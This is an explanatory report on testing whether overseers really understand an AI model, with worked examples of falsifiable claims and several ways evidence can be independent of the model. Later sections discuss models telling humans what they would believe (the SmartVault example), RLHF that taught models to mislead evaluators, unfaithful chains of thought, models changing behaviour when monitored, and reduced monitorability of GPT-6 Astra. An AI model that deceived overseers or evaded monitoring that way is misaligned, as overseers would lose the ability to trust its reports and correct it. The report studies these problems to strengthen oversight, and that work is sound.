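# Checking whether people understand an AI model, without taking the model's word for it

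## What it means to understand a model, and how to state the claim

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, that nobody wrote by hand. Engineers choose the network's layout and a training procedure, which gradually adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are close to the desired ones. The large language models behind today's chatbots are neural networks with billions of weights. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers need only design the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

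People are still responsible for deciding whether to release an AI model, whether to act on its output, and what to change when it goes wrong. In this report, the person who makes these decisions is the overseer, and the model she is responsible for is the target model. When she says she understands the target model, she may be right, or she may be repeating the model's description of itself or the output of a tool built from the model. These can sound the same to other people. Before anyone can check which is true, she has to say what she is claiming.

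### Inside a network

A network computes in layers. In the simplest design a layer takes a list of numbers *x*, multiplies it by a table of weights *W*, adds a second list *b*, and applies a fixed function *f*, for instance one that turns every negative number into zero:

*h* = *f*(*Wx* + *b*)

The resulting list *h* is the layer's activation. It becomes the input of the next layer, and so on until the last layer produces an output, such as a label or a probability for each possible next word. Anyone who has the weights can repeat this arithmetic, but it doesn't show what the four-hundredth number in the twentieth layer has to do with the answer.

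Interpretability is the study of that question. Sharkey and colleagues describe its most ambitious branch as reverse engineering in three steps: break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. The first step is hard because many neurons, the single numbers in an activation and the obvious choice of parts, respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features instead. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". The network often represents a feature as a direction in the space of possible activations, spread over many neurons.

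Researchers often use probes and sparse autoencoders to find features. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to detect a property they have chosen in advance, such as whether a sentence contains a negation. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a property chosen in advance. It is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions, which it learns during training. Researchers then look at which texts activate an entry and name it, but the name is only a hypothesis about what the entry represents.

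### Relying on a model without understanding it

People can often use technology well without understanding it at all. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker. They want operating instructions, not an explanation of short-range radio waves. The same words can also be a request to explain the mechanism, so it is easy to explain how to use something and feel that one has explained how it works.

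Reliance can even rest on careful evidence. In *Verifiability as a Complement to AI Explainability*, Patil and Heinrichs imagine a network that predicts a mental illness from a brain scan. The doctor wants the network because she cannot make this prediction herself, so she cannot check it either. Patil and Heinrichs propose also training the network to predict the patient's age and sex from the same scan. The doctor knows both, but they are not given to the network as input. If the network keeps predicting them correctly, she has some reason to accept the prediction she cannot check. They admit that all the predictions could be wrong at once, but this is unlikely if they are fairly independent of each other.

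Patil and Heinrichs accept that this leaves the network as opaque as before. They suspect that opacity may be unsolvable as systems grow, and offer a way of living with it. That seems a sensible position for a doctor, but it is less comfortable for an overseer, because a good record carries over only to cases like those on record. In their own example of a failure, an image network mistook a stop sign with a few small black and white rectangles on it for a 45 speed limit sign. Someone relying on the network's high accuracy could not have predicted that error, though someone who knew which parts of the picture drove the output might have.

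### Understanding as an ability

Philosophers have studied what the second person has that the first lacks. In a stock example from Duncan Pritchard, a homeowner works out that faulty wiring caused his house to burn down and tells his small child. The child now has a true belief, from a reliable source, about the cause of the fire. But she could not say whether the fire would have started with the current switched off, or what to look for in the next house.

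The philosopher Alison Hills builds an account on cases like this in *Understanding Why* (2016). On her view, to understand why something is so, a person must be able to follow an explanation of it, give one in her own words, and draw the right conclusion in a similar case where the reasons are different. She can get the belief from testimony, but testimony alone doesn't give her these abilities, although people often start to acquire them by hearing a good explanation. An overseer who has only read a model's account of itself is in the child's position, even if every word of the account is correct.

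Sliwa (2017) disagrees with Hills, arguing in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* that moral understanding is just the ability to know right from wrong, and that a set of abilities to explain and infer is too narrow to capture it. This dispute matters less than it might for examining an overseer, because both sides treat understanding as something a person can do, but it is a reason not to grade her only on how well she talks. Hills's subject is also narrower than the overseer's. Dishaw (2024), in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, observes that most recent work on moral understanding treats it as understanding why some particular thing is so. An overseer usually claims to understand the model as a whole, which covers an enormous number of particular outputs, most of which nobody has yet seen.

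In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, Ylikoski (2009) holds that understanding consists of knowledge of what depends on what. Following Wittgenstein, he denies that it is a sensation or a mental state. People show understanding by controlling a thing, predicting it, or explaining it to others, and with enough of it they can repair the thing or make a new one. Understanding comes in degrees, and someone understands more when she can handle a wider range of circumstances and predict more precisely. Ylikoski allows that a person may predict and control well without being able to put her knowledge into words, but adds that science requires the words too. Oversight presumably does as well, since an overseer has to justify her decisions to people who lack her practical skill.

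The examiner has to ask new questions, because a person could pass by memorising answers if she were asked only questions she had already seen.

The weights of many networks are open to inspection, and a patient person with a calculator could in principle work out any output exactly. Henk de Regt's work on intelligibility helps explain why this is not complete understanding. He proposes that a theory is intelligible to scientists when they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without doing the exact calculation. For example, a physicist who thinks of a gas as a crowd of flying particles can tell that heating a sealed container raises the pressure before she writes down an equation. The person with the calculator can't anticipate outputs in this way, because she has to run the model by hand to get each answer and learns nothing from it about the next one.

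Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that opacity by itself does not stop scientists from understanding the world through a model. They are limited by a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is about, which she calls link uncertainty. A network that classifies skin lesions can add to medical understanding because independent research already links the look of a lesion to disease. Without such research, knowing the code line by line would not help much. This looks right, and it is compatible with everything above, because Sullivan is writing about using a network to understand skin cancer. An overseer who understands skin cancer better thanks to the network may still be unable to say what would make the network fail.

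### Why the feeling of understanding is poor evidence

The easiest way to find out whether someone understands a model would be to ask them. Psychologists have a good idea of how accurately people judge their own understanding of other things.

In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published the basic experiment showing that people overestimate how well they understand how things work, which they called the illusion of explanatory depth. As Gaviria and Corredor (2024) describe it in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items such as a zipper and a can opener. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them, answered a question that only someone who knew the mechanism could get right, read an expert's explanation,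 and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell. Other researchers later used two of the original studies to calculate the drop as 0.49 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect by the usual convention. Ylikoski adds that participants were often shocked at their own ignorance, and that the effect occurs mainly with explanations, since people judged quite accurately how well they knew facts, procedures and stories.

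They suggested four causes, and all four apply to an overseer with an interpretability tool. People confuse what they have in their heads with what they can read off an object in front of them, and the overseer has a dashboard open. People who know what a part is for, such as a car's brakes, assume they also know how it works, and an overseer who sees a feature labelled "negation" can make the same mistake. Explanations have no clear end point, so it is hard to notice when one is incomplete. And people rarely have to produce explanations, so they have no record of past failures to learn from.

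Expertise may not protect a person from overrating her own understanding. In *The Curse of Expertise (2016)*, better-educated participants judged their grasp of everyday topics accurately but overrated their grasp of topics from their own college major, apparently because they did not realize how much detail they had forgotten.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, applied the experiment to explanations of an AI model. The model was a small random forest, which is a set of decision trees that vote, trained on seven facts about loan applicants to predict the risk of default. For each applicant, participants saw the prediction and a coloured table of Shapley values, which divide the gap between the average prediction and that applicant's prediction among the applicant's features. The average predicted risk was 32%, and for one applicant, having three or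 more dependents might lower the predicted risk by 7 percentage points. Forty people did the study with a moderator on a video call, and 107 crowd workers did it alone.

Participants explored the explanations, wrote down how they thought the model worked, took an eight-question test on predicting its outputs, and then saw their marks. After each stage they rated their understanding from 1 to 7. The crowd workers also gave a rating at the start, when they had seen predictions without explanations.

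| Average self-rating after... | Moderated (40) | Crowd workers (107) |
|---|---|---|
| seeing predictions only | – | 4.33 |
| exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| taking the prediction test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| seeing their marks | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Between exploring the explanations and seeing their marks, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the crowd workers lowered their rating of their own understanding. Both groups did poorly on the test, averaging 2.85 and 2.66 correct answers out of 8, when guessing would give 1.86 (six questions had five options and two had three). They did better than chance, so they knew something about the model. They may have learned it from the explanations, but nobody took the test without seeing them, so there is no comparison to confirm this. Yet they had rated themselves above the middle of a scale on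 which 4 meant understanding the relative importance of the features.

As the table shows, having to write an explanation lowered people's ratings of their own understanding when they had a moderator, but had little effect on those working alone and fast. Taking the test did not lower ratings in either group, but seeing which answers were wrong did. Crowd workers then rated their understanding lower, on average, than before they had seen any explanations. An examiner who lets the overseer try some predictions and then asks how it went will therefore learn very little unless someone marks the answers first.

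Chromik and colleagues limit their findings to educated lay people, one data set and one style of explanation. Professionals might do better, though the paper cites earlier work in which data scientists and machine-learning engineers took the charts of interpretability tools at face value.

*Broad effects of shallow understanding* describes three preregistered studies in which explaining how a zipper works also lowered people's ratings of how well they understood how snow forms. This complicates the usual account, in which explaining something exposes gaps in one's knowledge of that particular thing. Explaining may make people more modest in general. If so, the lowered rating measures understanding no better than the inflated one it replaced, and an overseer who becomes more modest about her model has not shown where her knowledge of it stops.

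Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett extended the worry to research done with AI in a 2024 essay, *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, which argues from existing studies and reports no new experiment. Besides the illusion of depth, they describe an illusion of breadth, in which scientists mistake the hypotheses their AI tools can test for all the hypotheses worth testing, and an illusion of objectivity, in which they treat a tool as free of any standpoint although it inherits one from its data and makers. An illusion similar to that of breadth can arise in interpretability, where a tool lists the features it is able to find and people can mistake the list for a full inventory of the model. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that easy access may make matters worse, because people may count as their own knowledge whatever they could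 quickly get from a search engine or an AI.

### Four abilities a claim may assert

If understanding is an ability, the claim "I understand this model" is incomplete until the overseer says what she can do. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals such as controlling it. That definition includes several abilities, and people can have some without the others.

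The most modest claim is that she can predict what the model will output for a given input. Researchers call the degree to which an explanation makes this possible simulatability. The next claim is that she can say what would change the output. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that learned to identify fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Suppose an overseer works with such a model and a set of ordinary angling photographs. She predicts "fish" every time and is nearly always right. But if she is asked what happens when the hands are cropped out, she confidently gives the wrong answer, because the fish and the fingers always appeared together in her photographs.

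A third ability is saying which internal part does the work. Here the best example is a small network that learned modular addition, which is addition on a clock face: with a clock of *p* hours, the sum starts again from zero when it reaches *p*. Anyone who can add predicts all the outputs of that network and also knows what would change them, since raising one input by 1 moves the answer on by one hour. Nobody guessed how the network did it. Neel Nanda and colleagues took it apart in 2023 and found that it turned each number into sines and cosines at a few frequencies and combined them with the trigonometric identities for sums of angles. For inputs *a* and *b*, it in effect scored every candidate answer *c* by adding up terms of the form

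cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*)

for a handful of whole numbers *k*. Each term reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct sum. At a wrong *c* the waves of different frequency fall out of step, so that the right answer stands out. As Sharkey and colleagues put it, researchers understood this strategy only in retrospect. A lifetime of correct predictions would not have revealed it.

The most demanding ability is rebuilding the model, or part of it. An engineer might discover that deleting one block of a language model ruins its French but leaves its English intact, yet she may have no idea how to write a replacement for that block. In rebuild tests, examiners give someone only the explanation and see whether they can build a working copy from it.

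Training a second network does not count as "building" the model, because the training procedure finds the solution and the engineer can remain ignorant of how it works. A copy that gives the same outputs may also work quite differently inside. For example, a pocket calculator reproduces every sum of the clock network without using cosines. The four abilities therefore do not form a ranking in which each includes the ones below it. Someone who claims to be able to build the model should say whether she means its behaviour or its mechanism.

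### Writing a claim that can fail

In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) starts from the premise that scientific explanations are always incomplete, so incompleteness alone doesn't make them faulty. He recommends practices that reveal the gaps, including preregistration (publishing predictions and an analysis plan before seeing the data) and formal modelling (writing the explanation as mathematics or code). An overseer can do both on a small scale.

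In an invented example, the overseer of a sentiment classifier, a model that labels text positive or negative, makes what we will call the negation claim, "This sentiment classifier adds up the sentiment of words and reverses it after a negator such as 'not'." The claim may well be true, but as it stands almost nothing could show it to be false. If the classifier labels "Not only funny but clever" as positive, she can reply that "not only" is a special case. If it gets a long sentence wrong, she can say the claim didn't cover long sentences. She needs to settle four things before the test.

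*Which behaviour.* The label, positive or negative. She makes no claim about how confident the classifier is.

Her claim covers English sentences from film reviews that have at most twenty words, contain at most one negator from the list "not", "never", "no", and don't contain the phrase "not only". She may exclude whatever she likes if she does it now, but each exclusion reduces what she claims to understand.

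*At what level of detail.* The scale that Chromik and colleagues used shows how far apart the possible answers are. At level 1 a person can name the features that the model has access to; at level 4 she knows their relative importance; at level 7 she knows the absolute effect of each value and how the values interact. The negation claim is about an interaction, so it needs numbers. Say that she fixes a list of word scores *s*, with "good" and "funny" at +2, "clever" at +1, "terrible" at −3 and every unlisted word at 0, and decides that the reversal runs from the negator to the next punctuation mark. Then for a sentence of words *w*₁, *w*₂, ... the claim becomes

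*S* = *r*₁*s*(*w*₁) + *r*₂*s*(*w*₂) + ...

where *r* is −1 for a word between a negator and the next punctuation mark, and +1 for any other word. The label is positive when *S* is above zero and negative when it is below. For "The acting is good, but the plot is not clever" the sum is 2 − 1 = 1, so the classifier should label it positive. Sentences with a sum of exactly zero get no prediction, and she should report how many there are, since a rule that is silent on half the reviews explains at most the other half.

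Her claim allows at most 10 disagreements on 200 sentences she has not seen before. It allows none on sentences of ten words or fewer, so that a single disagreement on a short sentence is enough to refute it. The limit of 10 is meaningful only when compared with the errors of a cruder method. If 180 of the 200 sentences were positive, always answering "positive" would miss only 20.

The choice of sentences matters as much as their number. A rival explanation is that the classifier treats "not" as a bad word with a score of −3 and doesn't reverse anything. For "The film was not good", the negation claim gives −2 and the rival gives 2 − 3 = −1, so both predict a negative label. An overseer could predict the labels of hundreds of sentences like this correctly and still be wrong about how the model works. "The plot was not terrible" distinguishes the two explanations, because the negation claim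 gives +3 and the rival gives −6.

The claim also changes with the ability it asserts, and so does the sentence that would refute it.

| Ability | The negation claim in that form | A result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting outputs | The label follows the sign of *S*. | "The plot was not terrible" comes out negative. |
| Saying what would change them | In a sentence with one scored word, putting "not" before that word turns the label round. | "The ending was funny" and "The ending was not funny" both come out positive. |
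| Saying which part does the work | One direction in the third layer's activations carries the reversal. With that direction removed, the classifier labels a sentence as if the negator were absent. | With the direction removed, "The film was not good" still comes out negative. |
| Building it | A programmer who has only the written claim can write a program that gives the same labels. | For "It is not a clever or funny film" the program gives negative and the classifier gives positive. |

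The last row also shows that the original wording was ambiguous. Two programmers who had only that sentence could reasonably disagree about how many words "reverses it after a negator" covers. If the reversal covers only the next scored word, "not a clever or funny film" scores −1 + 2 = 1 and gets a positive label. If it runs to the punctuation mark, the phrase scores −3 and gets a negative label. The overseer may have known which she meant and predicted well because of it, but she left it out of the claim.

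A real classifier would probably break a rule this strict within a few dozen sentences. She can then write a weaker or more complicated claim and test it on fresh sentences, and she will know more than she did before. She should not adjust the word scores after each miss and count the old sentences again, because with enough free scores she could fit nearly any set of labels. The source of the scores also matters, because if she got them by feeding the classifier one word at a time and copying its outputs, part of her explanation of the model is the model's own output.

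## Finding out which evidence came from the model itself

An overseer who copied her word scores from the classifier could fairly object that she had no other source, since nobody can find out how a particular classifier treats "funny" without running it or reading its weights. If coming from the classifier disqualifies her evidence, it disqualifies all evidence about how the classifier treats words, and checking her understanding "independently of the model" would be impossible.

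### The objection that no test is independent

Written out in steps, the objection goes like this:

1. To test a claim about a model, an examiner needs facts about that model.
2. She can get those facts only by running the model or reading it.
3. Whatever she gets by running or reading the model comes from the model, and so is not independent of it.
4. So no test of a claim about a model is independent of the model.

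The examiner needs facts about the model, and she almost always has to run or read it to get them. She could look at the training data and notice, for example, the fishermen's fingers in the fish photographs, but that only tells her what the model might have learned. It is a mistake, though, to treat all evidence from the model alike. A doctor can take a patient's temperature or ask him whether he has a fever. Both facts come from the patient, but only his answer depends on what he knows and is willing to say.

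An examiner can measure a model's behavior or use the model's statements about itself as evidence. When a sentiment classifier labels "The film was not good" as negative, the label is part of the behavior that a claim about how the classifier handles negation describes, so it can't be a mistaken report of that behavior. If a chatbot writes "I reverse the sentiment after a negator", the examiner can also record that as a fact about what the chatbot writes when asked. The statement becomes testimony once she takes it as evidence of how the chatbot works, and then she needs some reason to think it is true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) compares this with Daniel Dennett's approach to consciousness, which treats people's reports about their own minds as data on what they believe about themselves and leaves it to other methods to settle whether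 they are right.

They also recall Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. He satisfied a commission of experts, but when Oskar Pfungst had people ask him questions they did not know the answers to, he failed, because he had been reading small cues in the questioner's posture. All of Pfungst's evidence came from the horse, but the test was still good because Hans could fail it. Šekrst and Geld likewise require that any check on an explanation be able to refute it, and that the system's training could not have adapted to the check.

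### When a model can tell a test from ordinary use

A capable language model may change its behavior when it knows it is being monitored, whereas thermometers work partly because patients can't change their temperature on seeing one. Gizmodo reported that, according to OpenAI's own safety document for GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September 2026, telling the model about a monitor was enough to change its written reasoning in one evaluation.

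Such a test still accurately measures what the model does while being tested. But the overseer wants to know what it does in ordinary use, and the result only applies there if the model behaves the same way in both settings. Training may have affected whether it does. If so, the measurement has the same weakness as the model's testimony, because both depend on how the model responds to an examiner.

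She can reduce the problem by drawing her test inputs from records of ordinary use, so that the tests closely resemble it. Reading the model's internals helps only partly, because although the weights stay the same during a test, the activations depend on the input. If an input looks like a test, its activations show only how the model processes inputs that look like tests.

Šekrst and Geld discuss an attempt by Anthropic researchers to measure whether a model represents the difference between tests and ordinary use. The researchers compared test transcripts with ordinary traffic, pushed the model's internal states towards and away from apparent awareness of testing, and rewrote prompts to make them more realistic. Their measure changed as expected each time. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference, but point out that a state representing artificial wording or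 benchmark formatting would change in the same way, so the experiments don't show that the model believes it is in a test. This uncertainty matters less to an examiner than to a philosopher, because if any state tracks the difference, the examiner has reason to doubt that her results carry over to ordinary use, whatever the state represents.

Distinguishing between studying a model and relying on what it says about itself fully answers the objection for a small sentiment classifier, which is very unlikely to have learned to recognise an examiner. For a capable model, the distinction shows that an independent test is possible. But such a model might recognise that it is being examined and behave differently, so the examiner needs a further argument before applying the result outside the test.

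### Source, instrument and scoring

"Independent of the model" is too vague to use, because evidence can be independent in three ways. Evidence has independence of source if the target model did not produce the explanation, independence of instrument if the model did not supply the measuring tool, and independence of scoring if the model did not decide whether the explanation passed.

An experiment on people shows why it matters to mark where evidence came from. In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked participants to choose the more attractive of two faces, and on some trials secretly swapped the chosen photograph for the rejected one. Many participants didn't notice and gave reasons for choosing a face they had turned down, as Šekrst and Geld recount. A later analysis found few systematic differences in language between these explanations and the ones for real choices. The experimenters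 could identify the false explanations because they had their own record of each choice and didn't have to rely on what participants said.

| Evidence | Did the explanation come from elsewhere? | Did the measuring tool? | Did the marking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-explanation | No | No, the model's text is all there is | Only if someone tests what the text claims |
| Visible chain of thought (reasoning the model writes before its answer) | No | Yes, if people or an unrelated model read it | Rarely, since a correct answer doesn't confirm the steps |
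| Feature label written by a copy of the model | No | No, if the copy also does the measuring | Yes, if the examiner alters the feature and watches the output |
| Quiz the model set | Yes, if the overseer worked out her own account | No, the model chose the questions | No, if the model wrote the answer key |
| Recorded output | Yes, if a person wrote the claim | Yes, ordinary logging software | Yes, if someone compares it with a prediction made beforehand |

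People tend to trust a copy of the target model too much. The copy is a separate program and may have had extra training for its new job, but it shares the target's training history. Šekrst and Geld note that any way of talking about itself that the target picked up in training is also present in the copy. Agreement between the two therefore adds little independent evidence.

A quiz can mislead even when its answer key is correct. If a chatbot version of the sentiment classifier taught the overseer the negation claim and then tested her only on sentences like "The film was not good", she would get full marks even if the rival explanation were true. This could happen without any attempt to deceive her, because examples that fit an explanation are easy to produce.

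The three kinds of independence don't matter equally. An explanation that came from the model can still be good, and Šekrst and Geld cite Hans Reichenbach's distinction between how someone arrives at a hypothesis and how they justify it. The overseer may take her word scores from the classifier if the examiner then marks her predictions against fresh sentences. She should still say where she got the scores, because if she can't apply the rule without going back to the classifier, she will fail a closed-book test. A lack of independent marking is much worse, because the explanation would then pass even if it were wrong.

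### A reporter that tells people what they would believe

If a model is trained to answer questions about itself honestly, finding that its answers match what people already know might mean very little. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why, using "latent knowledge" for what a model has worked out internally but doesn't report.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an imaginary vault, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. An AI system controls the vault's many locks and sensors. A predictor at the centre of the system takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might interfere with the camera so that the video still shows a diamond after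 a thief has taken it. The predictor must represent the interference somehow, or it could not have predicted the video.

The owners therefore add a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on simple cases in which people are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this could produce. A direct translator looks up what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into words. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the video. With *z* for the predictor's state, *v* for the predicted video, *a* for the actions and *q* for the question, every training case has

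*T*(*z*, *q*) = *H*(*v*, *a*, *q*) = the human's answer,

where *T* is the translator and *H* the simulator. Both get a perfect training score, so nothing in the score favours the honest one. They come apart only when the video would fool a person. Then *T* gives "no" and *H* gives "yes". If people sometimes mislabel the training cases, matters get worse, because the simulator copies their mistakes and gets the better score.

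For an overseer the consequence is easy to put in terms of probability. How far a piece of evidence should shift her between two hypotheses depends on the ratio

*P*(agrees with her | translator) / *P*(agrees with her | simulator).

On questions she can judge correctly, both probabilities are close to 1, so their ratio is about 1 and the evidence barely changes her belief. A thousand agreements are no more useful than ten. They rule out a reporter that answers at random, but not one that gives the answers she would have reached anyway.

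Christiano and colleagues look for a remedy through a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker looks for a conceivable case where it fails. Some proposals involve collecting cases in which the truth and human opinion differ. For example, a trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and label the result herself. Suppose she exploits one of a hundred software flaws while the observers check three others. A simulator of the observers would give the wrong answer and be penalized. But a simulator that reasoned more thoroughly with the same human concepts would check all hundred flaws and do as well as the translator. It would fail only later, when the AI used a physical effect unknown to humans.

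AI assistants could teach people about such effects first. The breaker replies that training a network may take fewer resources to acquire some knowledge than anything resembling science, so explaining all of it to people could take far more resources than building the vault's AI did. A more speculative proposal is to skip the science and search directly for the picture of the world that would let people predict best. That picture might not contain anything recognisable as a diamond, in which case people couldn't use it to label the cases.

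The other proposals leave the data unchanged and penalise some feature that a simulator ought to have. One could penalise complexity, since a simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. But that model stays the same size while the predictor can grow without any clear limit, so translating the predictor eventually becomes more complicated than simulating a human. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about penalising computing time, because a translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, though they couldn't show that the training cases would be hard enough for this advantage to matter. One could also compare answers across many similar situations and penalise inconsistency, but a dishonest reporter might learn to give consistent answers. They consider their argument for this objection far from conclusive, and think some consistency check may still work.

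They reject a method if they can conceive of a single way it could fail, so they haven't shown that training is likely to produce a human simulator. They find it plausible at first sight that the simplest method would produce an honest reporter. Christiano put the chance that a solution for the worst case exists at perhaps 50%. Whether or not such a solution exists, an overseer needs cases in which someone else knows that her judgement is wrong, which is one reason for holding blind audits.

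### Persuasion without correctness

The human simulator is a thought experiment, but there is some evidence about what happens when developers train a model to win human approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers collect people's ratings of a model's outputs, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then train the first model to score highly with the second.

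The researchers worked with two small models, each with about seven billion weights. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs, and its training rewarded programs that passed two simple tests, which stood in for the cursory tests people tend to write. The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and ten students with programming experience. The readers had three minutes per question and could see the passage. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it. None of them knew whether an output came from before or after the training.

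| Task and training reward | All judgements that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted as correct, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chat preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely improved. In one setting, the readers did worse than chance. They were still making an effort, as they used the full three minutes throughout, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs. A probe that was almost perfect at spotting bad code from a deliberately sabotaged model also did little better than chance here.

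*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, identified problems in the training code behind this result, which had looked like strong evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead. The code cut each story to its opening few hundred words, and they estimated that in 86 to 88% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer from what was left. The reward model never saw the story. Under these conditions the model can't learn to answer correctly, so it can only learn to sound right. About a third of the programming prompts were also too long and lost their endings.

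Chandna and colleagues repaired one of the three settings, which used general chat preferences, by giving both models the full story and switching to a newer language model. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original. They didn't rerun the other two settings or repeat the study with human judges, and they don't dispute that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead.

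The error rates are therefore poor evidence of how often normal training has this effect. They still measure how often people accepted wrong answers, and the flawed set-up uncomfortably resembles what happens when an overseer asks a model about its own workings. There too, whoever rewards the explanation may have no access to the facts and can only judge it by how it sounds.

### Chains of thought and self-explanations

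Language models get more questions right when they write out a chain of thought first. The chain is often an incomplete record of how they reached the answer, though it looks like a full one. Šekrst and Geld summarise experiments from 2023 in which researchers cut the chain short or inserted mistakes, and the model often still gave the same answer. In other experiments, from 2023 and 2025, researchers put a biased hint into the prompt, and models followed it without mentioning it in the chain.

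People have similar trouble. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often can't observe what caused their judgements, and explain them with plausible general beliefs instead. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon qualified this, arguing that people report what they were attending to during a task more reliably than they explain why they decided as they did. By analogy, a chain of thought written during the work may deserve somewhat more trust than a self-explanation written afterwards. A model's list of the facts it used may likewise deserve more trust than its account of why they mattered. The analogy may not hold, so an examiner would have to check it for each model.

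Safety teams want a chain of thought to show signs of misbehaviour when the model misbehaves, even if it doesn't fully explain the model's behaviour. This property is called monitorability. A chain can be monitorable without being faithful, since one incriminating sentence is enough to start an investigation even if the rest describes the computation poorly. But a chain without such signs is reassuring only to the extent that it would have looked different if the model had misbehaved.

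OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was substantially less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the system card, quotes OpenAI as finding the decrease in standard evaluations as well as in tests that encouraged the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI adds that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which its staff instructed the model to evade, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. It says it takes the trend seriously and that preserving monitorability remains a core goal.

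Both of OpenAI's findings can be true, since a model may misbehave less often and also be harder to catch when it does. But a developer that loses monitorability loses one way to confirm that misbehaviour is rare. Tomek Korbak of OpenAI wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now", The Stack reported. Astra uses a looped design, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly. Several other experts told Fortune (2026) they were more worried that other companies would take this technique further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning steps at all.

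### Letting the model teach

An overseer can still talk to the model. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) argue that she should talk to it much more. In what they call agentic interpretability, the model takes the initiative over a long conversation, estimates what she knows and where she is confused, and adapts its explanations to help her understand it better.

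Kim and colleagues make a good case for having models teach people. A teacher can notice and correct a misunderstanding, while someone reading a chart of features has to find her own mistakes. Models may also come to use concepts that people don't have. Researchers have already taught chess grandmasters new ideas taken from AlphaZero, a chess program that plays better than any human. Kim and colleagues imagine a version that could discuss these ideas with a player and set puzzles just beyond her current ability. They fear that without such help, people will fall further behind the models they use.

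Kim and colleagues think that if a model deceives people successfully, methods that inspect its internals may suit high-stakes uses better. They suggest that researchers could still question the model while altering its internal states, and look for contradictions. Even a cooperative model may teach people something false, since they write that models "do not know why they behave as they do". They hope that person and model can find out together by trying cases.

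That makes the final examination important, and their proposals for it differ in how far they exclude the model that did the teaching. In the best one for an overseer, the person predicts what the model will do on new inputs, and the examiner compares her predictions with what it does. Even if the model taught her everything she knows, its only role in the examination is to be measured, as long as someone other than the model picks the inputs and she can't consult it. Quizzes that the model writes are useful for finding gaps during the lessons, but they shouldn't be part of the examination.

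When nobody can look up the right answer, Kim and colleagues suggest measuring success at some outside task, such as whether a chess player's rating goes up. The rating depends on games against opponents, so the program teaching her has no part in scoring her. But she could become a stronger player and still be unable to predict the program's next move.

Kim and colleagues would also accept an improved model as evidence of understanding. They reason that if a person changes the target model *M* into *M′*, and *M′* does better by a standard that people set, she must have known something useful. People or ordinary tests can judge the improvement, but it may be due to the teacher's advice rather than her understanding. In one of their examples, the user learns from the model that it understands a code base poorly and that she should put the documentation into its instructions. She could follow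 that advice and get a better model without knowing why it worked. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the objection that this design may measure only improvement in the model. An examiner could get around this problem by asking her to choose the change herself and to predict beforehand which outputs it will alter.

Because human studies are slow and expensive, they also propose using language models as the students while researchers develop a teaching method. This quickly indicates whether an explanation contains usable information, but it can't replace testing a person. If the student is a copy of the teacher, it may do well because it already behaves like the model it is supposed to be learning about.

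## Testing whether the overseer can predict the model

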